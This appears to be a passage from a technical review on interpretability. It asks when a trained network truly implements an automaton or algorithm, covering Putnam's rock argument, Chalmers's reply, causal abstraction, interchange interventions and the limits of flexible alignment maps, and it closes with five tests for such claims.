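Setting η to zero predicts when a network will switch to memorising. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty ΔK quadruples the switching time, so the time should grow more than proportionally to ΔK. In the urn experiments, the switching time did grow faster than the number of sources, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. The formula also predicts that networks trained on many sources move slowly towards memorising, which the researchers observed. This contradicts an earlier claim that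 such networks only get closer to the general solution.

The theory covers only tasks where two solutions explain most of the behaviour, and it models the networks' predictions only on sequences from the training sources. It also doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Within these limits, it improves on the simple claim that a filter adapts to sources it has learned, because it predicts whether the learned sources are the exact training sources or the wider family they come from.

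### Does training for belief states help?

If transformers generalise poorly because they don't keep a compact state, training them to form one should help. Teoh and colleagues tested this with next-latent prediction, their method of adding forecasts of the transformer's next vector to the training. They used the random taxi journeys from Manhattan:

| Training method | Valid journeys | Compression | Valid journeys with 75% detours |
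| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Even the ordinary transformer did better than the one in the original study, which had scored 0.50 on compression and 74% with detours. Teoh and colleagues trained theirs for six passes through the data instead of one, so some of the original failure probably came from too little training.

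Next-latent prediction improved compression further, but models trained to predict several future tokens handled detours equally well. The benefit on detours may come from looking further ahead during training rather than from belief states in particular.

The difference was clearer in Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. On targets that hadn't appeared in training, the ordinary transformer solved 33.1% of the puzzles. When models were trained to predict one extra step ahead, the next-latent model solved 54.8% and the future-token model solved 39.2%. With eight steps, the gap almost disappeared (58.7% and 57.3%).

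These experiments tested new routes and targets rather than longer sequences, so they don't show that belief states solve the problems with parity or the flip-flop. There was also almost no gain on ordinary text. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.82% to at most 59.21% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

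## When does a network implement a model rather than merely fit its description?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. If he was right, saying that a recurrent network implements the two-state parity machine would be true but uninformative, since a rock would implement it too. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains how the argument works and where it fails.

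### Putnam's rock

An automaton without inputs might alternate between two states, A and B. From 12:00 to 12:07, a rock goes through seven physical conditions, s₁ to s₇, one for each minute. The conditions all differ because radiation from the surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly. If A is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. Similar definitions work for any other automaton without inputs.

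Chalmers replies that an automaton has rules for every state, while Putnam's mapping covers only one run. If the air had been warmer at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that the mapping leaves out. For a system to implement an automaton, every transition in the automaton's table must hold reliably, including those for states and inputs that didn't occur. A network that reads 1101 therefore implements the automaton only if its state would also have matched the table had the third bit been a 1.

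Chalmers then found a loophole in this stricter definition. Suppose a device keeps a record of all its inputs. The record determines which state any automaton would be in after those inputs, so an observer can map each record to that state. With one small addition to cover states that no input leads to, the device implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. If such a device always outputs 0, it would implement a machine that tests numbers for primality and outputs 0 whatever the result.

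A network that keeps a record of its inputs can fit an automaton's description without implementing the automaton. A transformer usually has such a record because it keeps vectors for all earlier tokens. The recurrent network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on parity also had one early in training, when each training string led to its own state. An observer could have labelled those states "even" or "odd", and every transition up to the training length would have fitted the two-state table for parity, although the network had only memorised the strings.

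Chalmers closes most of the loophole by requiring a state to have several components, each in its own part of the system. The rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations from different histories. A system could still meet these conditions without performing the computation if every part recorded the contents of all the others, but with three parts it would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that his definition wrongly counts such impossibly large systems as implementations. The definition may also exclude real computers that store a variable in different places at different times.

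Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period. A trace isn't enough to explain a network, because the explanation should also cover inputs the network hasn't yet received.

### Two automata in one wheel

Even if every transition holds, the observer still chooses where one state ends and the next begins. Suppose a network's state is the position of a dot on a wheel with six equal sectors, numbered 0 to 5. The dot starts in sector 0. Each 1 in the input moves the dot forward by one sector, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

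| Sectors that count as one state | Resulting machine |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 2, 4 / 1, 3, 5 | Two states: is the number of ones odd? |
| 0, 3 / 1, 4 / 2, 5 | Three states: what is the remainder when the number of ones is divided by 3? |
| 0, 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 | No deterministic automaton, because a 1 sometimes changes the state and sometimes doesn't |

The first two divisions give different automata, and both meet Chalmers's condition for all states and inputs. The third does not meet it, so the observer is not completely free to choose a division.

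The network's output can show which automaton it uses. Suppose the network outputs only whether the sector number is odd. Turning the wheel by three sectors changes the output, even though the sector number's remainder after division by three stays the same. Turning it by two changes that remainder and leaves the output the same, so the network doesn't use the remainder, although its state contains it.

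Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argued that the observer's choice of measurement can change even the class of machine needed to describe a system. In their example, a wheel marked with a dot turns steadily without input, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and their lengths differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can have any length, so recognising these sequences requires a stack or a counter. If the observer divides the wheel into thirds instead, each turn produces three runs of nearly equal length, and a machine with one stack can't recognise these sequences. Kolen and Pollack conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system.

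Their result depends on dividing the wheel, but also on pooling wheels of many speeds, or letting one wheel's speed vary, and on treating each turn as a separate sentence. A single wheel at a fixed speed, divided in half, produces at most three sentences, which a finite automaton can recognise. A researcher studying a trained network also has less freedom, because the task fixes the inputs and outputs.

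In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen describes a problem that dividing the state space more finely can't solve. He ran a three-unit network without input from 1,000 starting states, all within 0.01 of one point. By the seventh step, some gave different outputs from others, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region occupied by the network's states. An extraction method that puts the starting states in one cell will find a state that leads to different outputs for no visible reason. The query method of Weiss and colleagues guards against this by comparing later outputs, but only within the range of its tests. The problem doesn't arise in networks whose attractors pull nearby states together.

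### Causal abstraction

Researchers now use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability research that should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard propose it as an account of what it means to implement a computation.

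They illustrate it with a small network that reads four bits, x₁ to x₄. The proposed algorithm checks whether x₁ matches x₂ and whether x₃ matches x₄, then whether these two checks gave the same result. The answer is "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even, so the algorithm computes parity in pairs. The test has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one. Here B₁ records whether x₁ and x₂ match, B₂ does the same for x₃ and x₄, and C records whether B₁ equals B₂.
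2. Assign each variable its own units in the network and a rule for reading its value from them. In the example, one unit holds x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. B₁ is "match" when the two units are equal.
3. Run the network on two inputs and copy the units for one variable from the second run into the first.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm and check that the outputs agree. Repeat this for other inputs and variables.

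For example, 1101 has a match in the first pair and none in the second, so the answer is "no". The answer for 0100 is also "no", but its first pair doesn't match. If we copy the units for B₁ from 0100 into the run on 1101, neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm outputs "yes". If the network also outputs "yes", the edit can't have just copied over the other input's answer, which was "no".

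The two-state automaton gives the same answers as the network on all 16 inputs, but it reads one bit at a time, so it computes the parity of the first three bits before it reads the fourth. The network's hidden units don't contain this value, because when x₃ and x₄ match, the units don't show whether both are 0 or both are 1. The network therefore implements the pairwise algorithm, not the automaton.

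Trained networks often spread a variable over many units. In that case, researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back to activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Giving each variable its own coordinates is an extra requirement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

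### When the mapping does the work

Training the alignment map brings back Putnam's problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves its task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that the activations at every layer can produce every output, and that the network solves the task.

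The first assumption plays the same role as Chalmers's record of inputs. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. Swapping coordinates between two runs creates combinations that never occur in normal use, but the map can convert each of these into an activation that produces the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be trained. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. With a flexible map, intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

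On the largest model, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Even the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data.

One response is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, allows only linear maps that can't enlarge a vector. But a linear map misses any variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

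Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on later layers. Suppose its value, g, is −3 in a sentence about a man and 3 in one about a woman. Another coordinate, s, controls the next verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". In both sentences s is −1.

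A rotation can turn g + s into a single coordinate, up to scale. Copying g + s from the woman's sentence into the man's, while keeping g − s fixed, raises the sum from −4 to 2 and so adds 3 to both g and s. This brings s to 2, and the verb changes to "are". The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb's number, although changing g alone would have no effect. The researchers found such false features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more general than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

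Another response is to count the cost of the mapping. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define what it means for a physical system to emulate an abstract machine. Let φ(y) be the set of physical states that represent the machine's state y, g the machine's update rule and f the physical system's. The system emulates the machine if, for every y,

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

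Every physical state that represents the machine's state y must move to one that represents the machine's next state. Wolpert and Korbel show that many systems emulate infinitely many machines, depending on how the observer decodes their states. To stop the observer from hiding the computation in the encoding or decoding, they suggest limiting the time or memory these steps may use, for example to a polynomial in the input's length.

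Even a polynomial time limit on the decoder is too loose for finite automata. An automaton takes one step per symbol, so a polynomial-time decoder could read a stored copy of the input and run the automaton itself. The decoder has to be too weak to do the task, just as a linear map is too weak to compute parity on long strings.

### Criteria for choosing a description

More than one description may pass these tests, so researchers also need reasons to prefer one. In *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, Eliasmith (2010) argues that noise limits the brain to what a finite automaton can do, and that computational, dynamical, statistical and control-theoretic descriptions could all capture its behaviour. He therefore judges a description by whether it has a simple mapping from data to states, divides the system into useful parts, accounts for variability, and identifies mechanisms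 that let us predict the effects of interventions.

| Description | Eliasmith's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Computational | Brain activity has no obvious discrete states, and the description usually ignores noise |
| Dynamical, as cognitive scientists use it | A few abstract parameters fit behaviour, but they rarely correspond to anything measurable in the brain |
| Statistical | Predicts data well but doesn't explain the mechanism |
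| Control-theoretic | Applies from single neurons to behaviour, includes noise, and separates a controller from the system it controls |

Eliasmith prefers control theory, but his reasons don't all carry over to artificial networks. Some trained networks do form discrete states, and a network that only predicts the next token has no obvious counterpart to the body a brain controls. He also wants one kind of description for the whole brain, but researchers can describe each trained network separately.

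His criteria are still useful. By these criteria, a Bayesian filter that only reproduces a network's predictions is a statistical description. It becomes a mechanistic one if researchers can locate the filter's belief in the network's activations and correctly predict what happens when they change it.

### Five tests for a claim

These arguments suggest five tests for the claim that a network implements a particular model:

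1. **The mapping is simple.** It should be too weak to do the task when applied directly to the input. Otherwise, the observer may be doing the computation.
2. **An untrained network fails.** The same method should score much worse on a network with random weights. The flexible maps on Pythia failed this test, as did the belief probe in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*.
3. **Interventions have the predicted effects.** The best edits are those for which the model predicts an output that neither original run gave. Researchers should also edit each part of a proposed variable separately, which would expose the false link between gender and verbs. On the wheel, the remainder machine has a simple mapping but fails this test.
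4. **The model predicts new behaviour.** Researchers should fix the mapping first, then try it on new inputs, such as unfamiliar names or longer strings. Putnam's rock fails here, as does a parity network that has only memorised its training strings.
5. **A cheaper rival does worse.** The rival might be a record of the last few tokens, a smaller automaton or a simple count. It should get an equally flexible mapping and face the same tests, including inputs on which its predictions differ from the proposed model's.
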